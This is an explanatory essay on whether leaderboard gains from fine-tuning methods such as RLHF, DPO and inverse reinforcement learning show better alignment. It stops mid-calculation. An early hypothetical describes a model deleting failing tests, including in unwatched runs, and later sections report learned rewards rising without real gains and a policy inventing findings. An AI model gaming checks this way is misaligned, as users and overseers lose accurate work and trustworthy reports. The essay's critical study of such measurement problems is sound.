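# Do gains on general language-model leaderboards show that a fine-tuned model is better aligned?

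## The question and the measurements behind it

A raw language model has learned only to continue text. Fine-tuning trains it further, turning it into an assistant that answers requests. Researchers often call new fine-tuning methods alignment methods, and they usually support that label with benchmark scores. They reason that if the model's average score rose, the method must have aligned it better.

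In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues further trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters using a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from example answers what a good answer is. The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, rose from 59.47% to 61.03%. Li and colleagues take results like this as a sign that learning a reward helps to align a model with human examples. They also scored a smaller model for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are more directly related to alignment. But the leaderboard average is based on school science questions, arithmetic problems and similar tasks, and it isn't obvious what a gain of 1.56 points on those has to do with alignment.

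It might have something to do with it. For the inference to work, though, all of this has to hold:

1. The method yields a reward, a number for any response that stands for how good people would find it, and this number ranks responses roughly as people would.
2. Training on the reward changes the policy (the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), and the new responses really are better, beyond scoring better.
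3. That improvement is what moves the leaderboard score, as opposed to extra knowledge or practice with the question format.
4. The same improvement shows up when people use the model for their own purposes.

The published number is only a leaderboard score. Anyone who concludes from it that the model is better aligned is assuming, without checking, that the reward is sound and that the model behaves well in use.

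### What "alignment" can mean

Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour follows what the people it serves intend. Researchers also use the word to mean matching the preferences people express when they rate responses, or behaving well when nobody is checking.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. She wants a program that works, so a model that deletes the failing tests has not done what she intended, even though every remaining test passes. A rater who compares two replies side by side, with no time to run the code, may still prefer the one that deleted the tests if its explanation reads better. And a model that repairs the program properly under review might delete the tests in a long unattended run whose output no one reads. Capability, meaning whether the model could find the bug if it tried, is a separate matter, because a very able model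 can still delete the tests and a weak one can try to repair the program and fail.

Ratings are the easiest of these things to collect, and developers use them as a stand-in for intention, but they are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on older sets of human preference data because the annotators disagree. Collecting ratings openly is also a form of observation, so the ratings give little evidence about what a model does unobserved.

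"Alignment" is also used more loosely, which causes some of the confusion. Li and colleagues introduce it as more or less another name for fine-tuning, in which a model is adapted to human-labelled data so that it performs as desired on certain tasks. In this sense, a higher score on a desired task is better alignment almost by definition. The claim that leaderboard gains show better alignment becomes doubtful, and worth testing, when a reader takes the word in its ordinary sense.

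*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's core capability from its alignment with human preference. LLaMA-13B, a model with no fine-tuning, scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 2.61 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by an AI judge. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations, scored lower on MMLU, at 37.3%, but more than twice as high on MT-Bench, at 5.95. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style the judge prefers, without adding much knowledge. Learning a preferred style falls short of following a user's intention, but the scores show that preference ratings can improve without a similar gain in knowledge.

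### How fine-tuning learns from people

Most of the disputed methods share a few components. Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy gives *y* in response to *x*.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** starts from demonstrations, each a prompt with one good response to imitate, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

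where 𝒟 is the set of demonstrations. In plain words, the policy learns to make the example responses as probable as it can. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT therefore comes down to practising the next token, over and over, on text that someone has chosen as good. Nothing in the formula identifies a bad response as bad.

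Preference pairs do carry that information. Each is a prompt with two responses, of which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked one as better. The **Bradley-Terry model**, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to a reward *r*:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred response and *y_l* the other one. The larger the gap between their rewards, the more likely a person is to choose the one with the higher reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt wouldn't change the predictions, and a reward of 4 means nothing without another response to compare it with. To build a reward model, developers usually copy the language model, replace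 its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy until the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** then trains the policy against that reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

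The policy π should write responses that score highly without moving far from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is usually the model after SFT. The second term, the KL penalty, is the KL divergence multiplied by β. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved as the average, over its own responses, of the logarithm of π/π_ref. The lower β is, the further the policy can move from π_ref to increase its reward, including toward responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

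In RLHF, unlike in SFT, the policy learns from responses it generates itself. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that RLHF's advantage over SFT comes from this difference and from the reward model's ability to generalise.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** reaches the same goal by a shortcut. On paper the RLHF problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

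$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run the other way, and solving it for the reward gives

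$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards, and in the gap the term cancels. What remains is an objective in the policy alone:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

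The policy should favour the better response over the worse one more strongly than the reference model does. This method uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, so any policy trained this way can also serve as a reward model, and researchers test such policies on reward benchmarks. This reward measures how the policy has changed from the reference model, so its accuracy depends on using the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues left the reference model out of the calculation, the DPO models they tried lost between 4.5 and 18 points of accuracy at telling better responses from worse. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy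 dropped to about the level of guessing.

### The three boards

Most of the scores in question come from three public leaderboards. RewardBench tests a reward model, while the Open LLM Leaderboard and MT-Bench test a policy. Zeng and colleagues report all three for a single method, so their paper covers both the reward model and the policy. None of the three leaderboards uses data from people using a model for their own work.

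**The first Open LLM Leaderboard** ran until June 2024, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, archived it and put a newer version in its place. It was a fixed-answer leaderboard, a ranking by accuracy on questions with known answers. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists these six tests:

| Test | Content | Worked examples before each question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | 25 | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
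| HellaSwag | Commonsense inference | 10 | Accuracy, adjusted for answer length |
| Winogrande | Commonsense reasoning about ambiguous sentences | 5 | Accuracy |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law | 5 | Accuracy, averaged over subjects |
| TruthfulQA | Falsehoods that are common online | 0, though six sample answers always come first | Share of probability on the true answers |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 5 | Exact match with the answer |

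Zheng and colleagues reproduce an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The options are that the money supply rises (the correct answer), falls, or stays the same, or that the purchase affects the discount rate. On all of these tests except GSM8K, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model never has to write a reply.

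The headline figure is the mean of the six scores, so it doesn't show which tests improved. A 1.56-point rise could come from small gains on all six, or from a gain of just over nine points on one and no change on the others. Hugging Face described the collection as a test of reasoning and general knowledge. Whether it also measures alignment is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept people use it to measure.

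**RewardBench** has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and wins if the chosen one gets the higher number, so guessing earns 50%. Lambert and colleagues sorted the prompts into four categories:

- Chat (358 prompts) mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's.
- Chat Hard (456) consists largely of trick pairs, in which the rejected response may be well written but answers a slightly different instruction.
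- Safety (740) has 490 prompts where the better response refuses or otherwise avoids harm, and 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where the better response simply helps.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct solutions with faulty ones: 447 in mathematics and 984 in computer code, where the two versions often differ by only a token or two.

In one of the Safety items, a writer asks for advice on describing an assassination in a book. The chosen response is a list of tips on scene-setting and suspense, and the rejected one is a refusal with a lecture about violence. This item is relevant to intention, because the refusal is based on a misreading of what the writer wants. But nearly half of the prompts test whether a reward model can detect a mistake in maths or code, which looks much more like capability.

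Manual checking did not remove every flawed item. In one from the Chat category, the user asks how many times certain words appear in a passage about the Amazon. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen response gives two and the rejected response gives one. Crediting a reward model for preferring the less wrong of two wrong answers is defensible, but a reader who sees only the score might assume the chosen answer was correct.

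Lambert and colleagues' overall score includes a fifth category, older preference test sets, at half weight. Zeng and colleagues average only the four main categories, so their figure is not directly comparable with those overall scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) have since built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, mostly to bring in new prompts written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

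MT-Bench is a preference leaderboard, which ranks models by how much a judge likes their responses. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The judge is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which grades each turn out of ten. A model's score is the mean of the 160 grades. In one writing conversation, the user asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks for it to be rewritten so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

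That second turn is a fair test of whether a model does what the user wants. But Zheng and colleagues also designed the set to separate models by core capabilities such as reasoning and maths, so a model can rise on the board by becoming more capable. They state that their study largely neglects safety and that it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. The board also overlaps with RewardBench, where 105 of the pairs in Chat and Chat Hard come from MT-Bench answers. RewardBench used GPT-4's grades to pick the better answer in each of those pairs, and people then checked the result. Agreement between the two boards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

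How far the grades can be trusted depends on the judge, and one of Zheng and colleagues' own examples gives some reason for caution. They followed the Federal Reserve question with a request for three examples of how the bond purchase affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself, while Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, gave a fluent answer about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it relevant and accurate. That answer was certainly more useful, but it said the purchase may raise mortgage rates, when buying bonds tends to lower them.

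## How a reward is learned from demonstrations

RLHF learns its reward from people's comparisons of responses. Li et al. and Zeng et al. use only demonstrations, and look for a reward that would explain why somebody wrote them. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn behaviour. Whether the inferred reward ranks responses the way people do depends on what the training contrasts the demonstrations with.

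### Why not simply imitate?

SFT does what reinforcement learning researchers call behaviour cloning, which means recording what an expert does in each situation and training a policy to do the same. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of the sky, where one training step teaches the model to write "color" after the question and the word "The".

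During training, the model always continues text written by the demonstrator, but in use it continues its own. If it writes an odd word early on, it has to continue from text unlike what it trained on, and its training included no practice at recovering. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

Zeng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the error bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of the response's length. To see roughly why, suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each token, and a mistake at token *t* of a response of length *H* spoils the remaining *H* − *t* tokens. The expected number of spoiled tokens is then about ε*H*²/2. With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 tokens in a response of 100 and about 20 in a response of 200. If the model recovered from each mistake immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The bound describes a worst case.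 Language models often recover from an odd word, and the bound doesn't show how much mistakes compound in a real fine-tuned model.

The obvious remedy is to let the model practise on its own text. Sun and van der Schaar point out that language models suit this well. A robot needs an environment to practise in, but a language model's environment only appends each new token to the text, so a developer can generate as many practice responses as the budget allows. The developer still needs a way to score them, which the learned reward provides.

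### Deriving the reward

Li and colleagues set up two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_{\theta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tilde y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\theta}(x,\tilde y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

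Here *y* is a demonstration, *ỹ* is a response the model generates, and θ denotes the reward's parameters. The outer line is the SFT objective and the inner line is the RLHF objective. Solving them together gives the reward whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, makes the demonstrations as probable as possible.

Taken literally, this would mean running RLHF to the end for every candidate reward. Some algebra avoids that. The inner problem has the exact solution that DPO also uses, so the log-probability of a demonstration is

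$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\theta(x)$$

The first term doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the optimisation. Nobody can compute the last term directly, but it equals the best value that any policy can reach on the inner problem, divided by β:

$$\log Z_\theta(x)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

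Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum with the signs reversed, so the nested problem becomes a contest between a reward and a policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Training the reward widens the gap between the demonstrations and the policy's own responses. Training the policy closes the gap again, because the policy learns to write responses that earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. For the reward, the direction of improvement is

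$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big]$$

where ℓ is the outer objective and the current best policy supplies *ỹ*. Each update raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of whatever the model writes at present. When the model's responses are statistically the same as the demonstrations, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

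This is a lot like training an RLHF reward model, which also compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Unlike in RLHF, though, nobody has read both responses, and the demonstration is always treated as the preferred one because of where it came from.

### Three responses, with numbers

Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third response. Rewards must lie between 0 and a limit *R*.

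SFT puts a probability of 1 on the third response, since that makes the demonstration as likely as possible. Under IRL, the best available reward is *R* for the third response and 0 for the others, which leads to the policy

$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}},\qquad \pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

With *R*/β = 2, the exponential is about 7.39. The third response gets 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two get 1/9.39 each, or about 0.11. (The published table has a 2 in the numerator for those two, but the probabilities only add up to one if it is a 1.)

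Li and colleagues count the probability left on the other responses as an advantage, because a pretrained model already contains a lot of useful information and SFT on a narrow set of examples can wipe some of it out. That seems fair, but the restraint comes only from the limit *R* on the reward. If the rewards start out equal and between the limits, the reward of the demonstration (the third response) rises at a rate of (1 − 0.33)/β, while each of the others falls at 0.33/β. When the demonstration's probability has reached 0.79, the gradient still pushes its reward up at 0.21/β. With *R*/β = 5, its probability would reach about 0.99. With no limit, it would approach 1, which is the SFT answer.

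The same holds in general. If the reward can take any value, any policy that the reference model could in principle produce is optimal for some reward, and the nested problem has the same solution as SFT. The two methods differ because of limits on the reward and the details of training. The demonstration also gives no information about the other two responses, which keep 0.11 each even if one is nearly as good as the demonstration and the other is dangerous.

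### From the formula to four algorithms

**Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT)** is the explicit version, with a reward model and a policy as separate networks. Li and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Draw prompts with their demonstrations, and have the current policy write its own response to each prompt.
2. Update the reward model *K* times along the gradient above, so that demonstrations gain and the policy's responses lose.
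3. Train the policy against the new reward, as in RLHF, and return to the first step, for *T* rounds in all.

Their experiments used *T* = 1, training the reward model once over the whole dataset and then the policy once, because a single round already did better than SFT. This saves time, but it also means that the reward model learned only to distinguish demonstrations from the starting policy's output. It was not updated on the responses that the policy later learned to write for a higher reward.

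**Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT)** drops the reward model. It uses the policy's implicit reward instead, as DPO does. Li and colleagues take the difference in implicit reward between the demonstration and the model's own response and put it through the logistic function, so that the policy maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right)$$

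This is the DPO objective with β = 1, using a demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own output as the rejected one. Training with it needs no more memory than SFT, though generating the responses takes extra time. The policy generates a new set of responses *T* times during training, and Li and colleagues suggest five as the default.

IRFT differs from SFT partly because of the logistic function, which gives more weight to pairs that the model separates poorly, and partly because it uses somewhat stale responses, which each update pushes the model away from. If a developer left out the logistic function and generated fresh responses at every step, the term for the model's own responses would average to zero, leaving only the gradient of SFT. This is because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so changes to them cancel out.

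**Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)** came first and started from a different idea. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between two versions of one model. The old version writes responses to the prompts in the SFT dataset. The new version learns to tell those responses from the human ones, then writes the responses for the next round. Chen and colleagues considered using the plain difference between the scores of the human and old-model responses as the objective, but that would let the scores of the old model's responses fall towards minus infinity. They chose the logistic loss because it flattens once the two scores are far apart.

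Li and colleagues show that SPIN is the special case of IRFT with *T* = 1, where the model generates all the responses once and is then trained on them without generating more. Repeating this procedure gives the later iterations of SPIN.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training objective reaches its best possible value only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the data. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithms approach a point where the gradient is zero, but they add that it is unclear what policy this is. Even Chen and colleagues' result, the stronger of the two, guarantees at most that the model will match the demonstrators, including their mistakes.

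**The alternating algorithm** of Zeng and colleagues goes back to separate networks and repeats the loop. They begin with an SFT model. In each iteration, they pair every demonstration with a response from the current policy and train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)\big]$$

They then improve the policy against this reward and use the improved policy to write the next set of rejected responses. The improvement step can use any policy optimisation method. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for summaries and an online form of DPO, which uses less memory than PPO, for chat.

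Zeng and colleagues also bound the error from having a limited number of demonstrations. The bound shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. It applies to the method's estimate of the likelihood of the demonstrator's responses, and the proof assumes that those responses are good.

| Method | Reward | When the policy writes new responses |
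|---|---|---|
| RFT | Separate model | Every round, with one round in the experiments |
| IRFT | Implicit in the policy | Several times in a run, five by default |
| SPIN | Implicit in the policy | Once per iteration |
| Alternating algorithm | Separate model | Once per iteration, with two iterations in the chat experiments |

### What the reward picks up

In all four methods, the training signal is the difference between demonstrations and the model's own output. Sun and van der Schaar derive the reward that a perfect classifier of the two would produce, which comes to

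$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the demonstrator writes this response, and the denominator is the probability that the model does. The paired loss of Zeng and colleagues has the same ideal solution, up to a constant for each prompt. The formula has no term for quality, so quality affects the reward only if demonstrators produce good responses more often than the model does. Any other difference between how demonstrators and the model write affects the reward in the same way.

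A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the demonstrators answer correctly 90% of the time and the model 75%. Suppose the demonstrators also begin 60% of their replies by restating the question, and the model 20%, whether or not the answer is right. A wrong answer that restates the question then gets a reward of log(0.6/0.2) + log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.18. A correct answer that doesn't restate it gets log(0.4/0.8) + log(0.9/0.75), or about −0.51. The wrong answer gets the higher reward, even though the demonstrators are more accurate than the model and the classifier is perfect.

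Chen and colleagues print a real pair that shows how hard such features can be to separate. The prompt is a question about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The demonstration opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then gives buses as the historical answer. The model's own reply is that 55% of commuters use cars, which is at least as plausible an answer as buses. A reward trained on this pair might favour admissions of ignorance, which most users would want. It might equally favour one stock phrase about current data, or penalise percentages.

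Another problem is that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't the best thing to do, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They also stress that many different rewards explain the same behaviour, an old difficulty with IRL. For example, a reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations.

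The language-model versions remove most of this ambiguity with a KL penalty, which assumes that demonstrators choose each response with a probability proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β). A response therefore counts as good if demonstrators give it more often than the reference model does. Kim and colleagues instead keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, and narrow that set by combining several demonstrators. Someone has to state in advance how far from optimal each demonstrator might be, which is information about quality that the demonstrations don't contain.

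### The reply: good demonstrations contain preferences

Li et al. and Zeng et al. both respond to the worry about missing preferences by arguing that human preferences are implicit in demonstrations, which reflect what people want from a response. On this view, a reward trained on demonstrations can recover those preferences.

Li and colleagues tested this on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired responses that people have compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained policies only on the preferred responses, then checked which response in unseen pairs each policy assigned a higher probability. The RFT and IRFT policies assigned a higher probability to the preferred response, while the SFT policy, trained on the same responses, assigned a higher probability to the rejected one. This is better evidence than the argument alone. Both responses in each pair come from a language model, so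 a method can't succeed just by detecting a different kind of author.

The reply is most convincing when the model is much worse than the demonstrators, because quality then accounts for a large part of the difference between them. In one such experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write summaries like those of a model with 6.9 billion, which supplied 10,000 demonstrations. But the larger model had itself gone through RLHF with human preference labels. The smaller model could do without such labels because it learned those preferences indirectly, from the larger model's summaries.

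### Changing what the reward compares

As a model approaches the demonstrators in quality, other differences between its responses and theirs matter more. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this makes the usual set-up risky. The demonstrators are often people or stronger models with their own choice of verbs and formatting, so the reward can end up depending on who wrote a response rather than how good it is. They expect this to be worst when demonstrations are contrasted with outputs from a model that has already had SFT on them, since the two are then close in quality but still differ in authorship. SPIN and the alternating algorithm both use that contrast.

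They fix this by leaving the demonstrations out of the reward's training data. They run SFT on the demonstrations, then train the reward to prefer the model's responses after SFT to its responses before SFT. Both sets of responses come from the same model family, so the demonstrator's quirks should affect the reward less.

They tested this with demonstrations from GPT-4, using the reward to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model. GPT-4 judged the results and preferred these picks to plain SFT responses in 68% of cases for harmlessness and 93% for helpfulness. Against picks by a reward model trained on preference pairs, the reward's picks won 42% and lost 23% for harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% for helpfulness. That is a good result for a reward learned without preference data. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome, so any bias towards its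 own style would have inflated the comparison with SFT. SFT also teaches style, so a reward for resembling the model after SFT partly rewards that style.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with reasoning, where each demonstration is a worked solution. When the labels ignored whether answers were correct, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with correctness. They then labelled a model's solution good if it reached the expert's answer, and an expert solution bad if they had deliberately added an error to it, so the good and bad groups each included solutions from both the model and the expert. The correlation rose to 0.54. Matching the answers alone raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 56%. However, this method uses the expert's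 final answer as an answer key, and most requests to an assistant have no such key.

### When the reward rises and the task doesn't improve

A reward can also apply to single tokens. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT already learns one. They prove that SFT is a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft Q-learning, and that the log-probability of each token under the SFT model splits into a reward and a change in value:

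$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here *s_t* is the text so far, *a_t* is the next token, and *V* measures how much reward is still to come. Over a whole response, all the *V* terms cancel except the first, so the total log-probability and the total reward rank responses to the same prompt in the same order.

In practice, this reward favors short answers, because a log-probability is never positive and extra tokens can only lower the total. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The difference measures how much the second half of training raised the probability of each token. In one example, they altered a correct wage calculation so that overtime paid 2.2 times the hourly rate instead of 1.2 times, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. An AI judge preferred their Llama model to its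 SFT version 60.6% of the time with the length correction, but only 49.8% without it.

They also calculate how much a gain in the learned reward guarantees. If the total learned reward of a response of up to *H* tokens rises by *m*, and the learned reward is wrong by at most *e* per token, the true reward rises by at least *m* − 2*He*. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, the total has to rise by more than 10 to guarantee any improvement. The "true" reward here is the one that explains the demonstrations, and it may differ from what people want.

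Fanconi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and found that the learned reward could rise without any lasting gain in accuracy on unseen questions. This happened more often when they scored every token. On GSM8K, the same model solved 38.4% of problems after training with token-by-token scores, compared with 70.1% after SFT and 85.8% after training with one score at the end of each solution. They attributed this to noise, since scoring every token amplifies the reward model's individual mistakes. Overall, the method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. But the reward could rise in both good and bad runs, so it took a separate test of accuracy to tell them apart.

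### Training the judge alongside the policy

Li and colleagues trained their explicit reward model for one round, and Zeng and colleagues trained theirs for two. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, kept updating theirs for thousands of steps. Their reward model is a language-model judge that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. This probability is the policy's only reward, though the policy must also use the right format.

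Bou and colleagues raise the surface-cue objection themselves, noting that the judge might separate the two sets by length, formatting or word choice, and that the policy would then learn only those features. They answer that the contest works as a curriculum, because once the policy has matched the length and formatting of the references, those features no longer help the judge, and further training pushes the policy towards deeper ones. Sun and van der Schaar also expect the easy differences to disappear as the model improves, but they expect the remaining difference to be authorship, while Bou and colleagues expect it to be quality. Which prediction is right in a given case probably depends on whether the policy can copy the surface features and whether the judge keeps learning after it has.

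The evidence for the curriculum is strongest on tasks with short, exact answers. On four-digit multiplication, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for one trained with an exact checker and 0.5% for SFT on the bare answers. On converting text descriptions of molecules into chemical formulas, the policy trained with the best judge reached 81.6% and the one trained with the checker 67.9%, but SFT reached 94.5%. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that answers like these can vary little in style.

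They also trained a policy to write abstracts for research papers. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the policy's prompt didn't mention the subject. For comparison, they trained another policy against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the subject in its instructions and a real abstract beside each generated one. The fixed judge's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, a topic outside the target field. With the judge that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical.

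In their hardest test, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who were shown a real abstract and a generated one picked the wrong one as real 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. As training went on, the policy began inventing preliminary findings to motivate the proposed work. This may be fair, since the prompt asked for a plausible abstract. But real grant abstracts also contain preliminary findings, and a judge that sees only the title and the text can't check whether anyone obtained them.

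## What the reward-learning papers report, score by score

A reward learned from demonstrations can pick up style as easily as quality, so it takes experiments to find out whether training on it gives a better model. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues ran four main ones:

| Experiment | Starting model | Demonstrations | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, explicit reward (RFT) | Pythia-1.4B after SFT | 10,000 responses from Anthropic-HH | A reward model |
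| Li and colleagues, implicit reward (IRFT) | Pythia-1.4B and Zephyr-7B-SFT | 50,000 UltraChat responses | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | Pythia-1B after SFT | 10,000 summaries by a larger model | A reward model, human labels and GPT-4o |
| Zeng and colleagues, chat | Mistral-7B-SFT | UltraChat responses | Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench and RewardBench |

OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat demonstrations, as Chen and colleagues note in their paper on SPIN, which used the same dataset. OpenAI had already trained those models on human preferences, so the models in the chat experiments learn indirectly from people's judgements.

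### The margin of error

Neither paper prints error bars beside its leaderboard scores, but the size of each test allows a rough estimate. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, a fresh set of *n* similar questions would typically move its score by about

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is the standard error. For the chat model that Zeng and colleagues started from, it comes to:

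| Test | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,172 | 58.10 | 1.44 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 42.96 | 1.73 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 77.26 | 1.18 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 39.88 | 1.35 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 82.23 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 59.72 | 0.41 |

TruthfulQA gives partial credit, so its figure is an upper limit. In the average, the six errors partly cancel:

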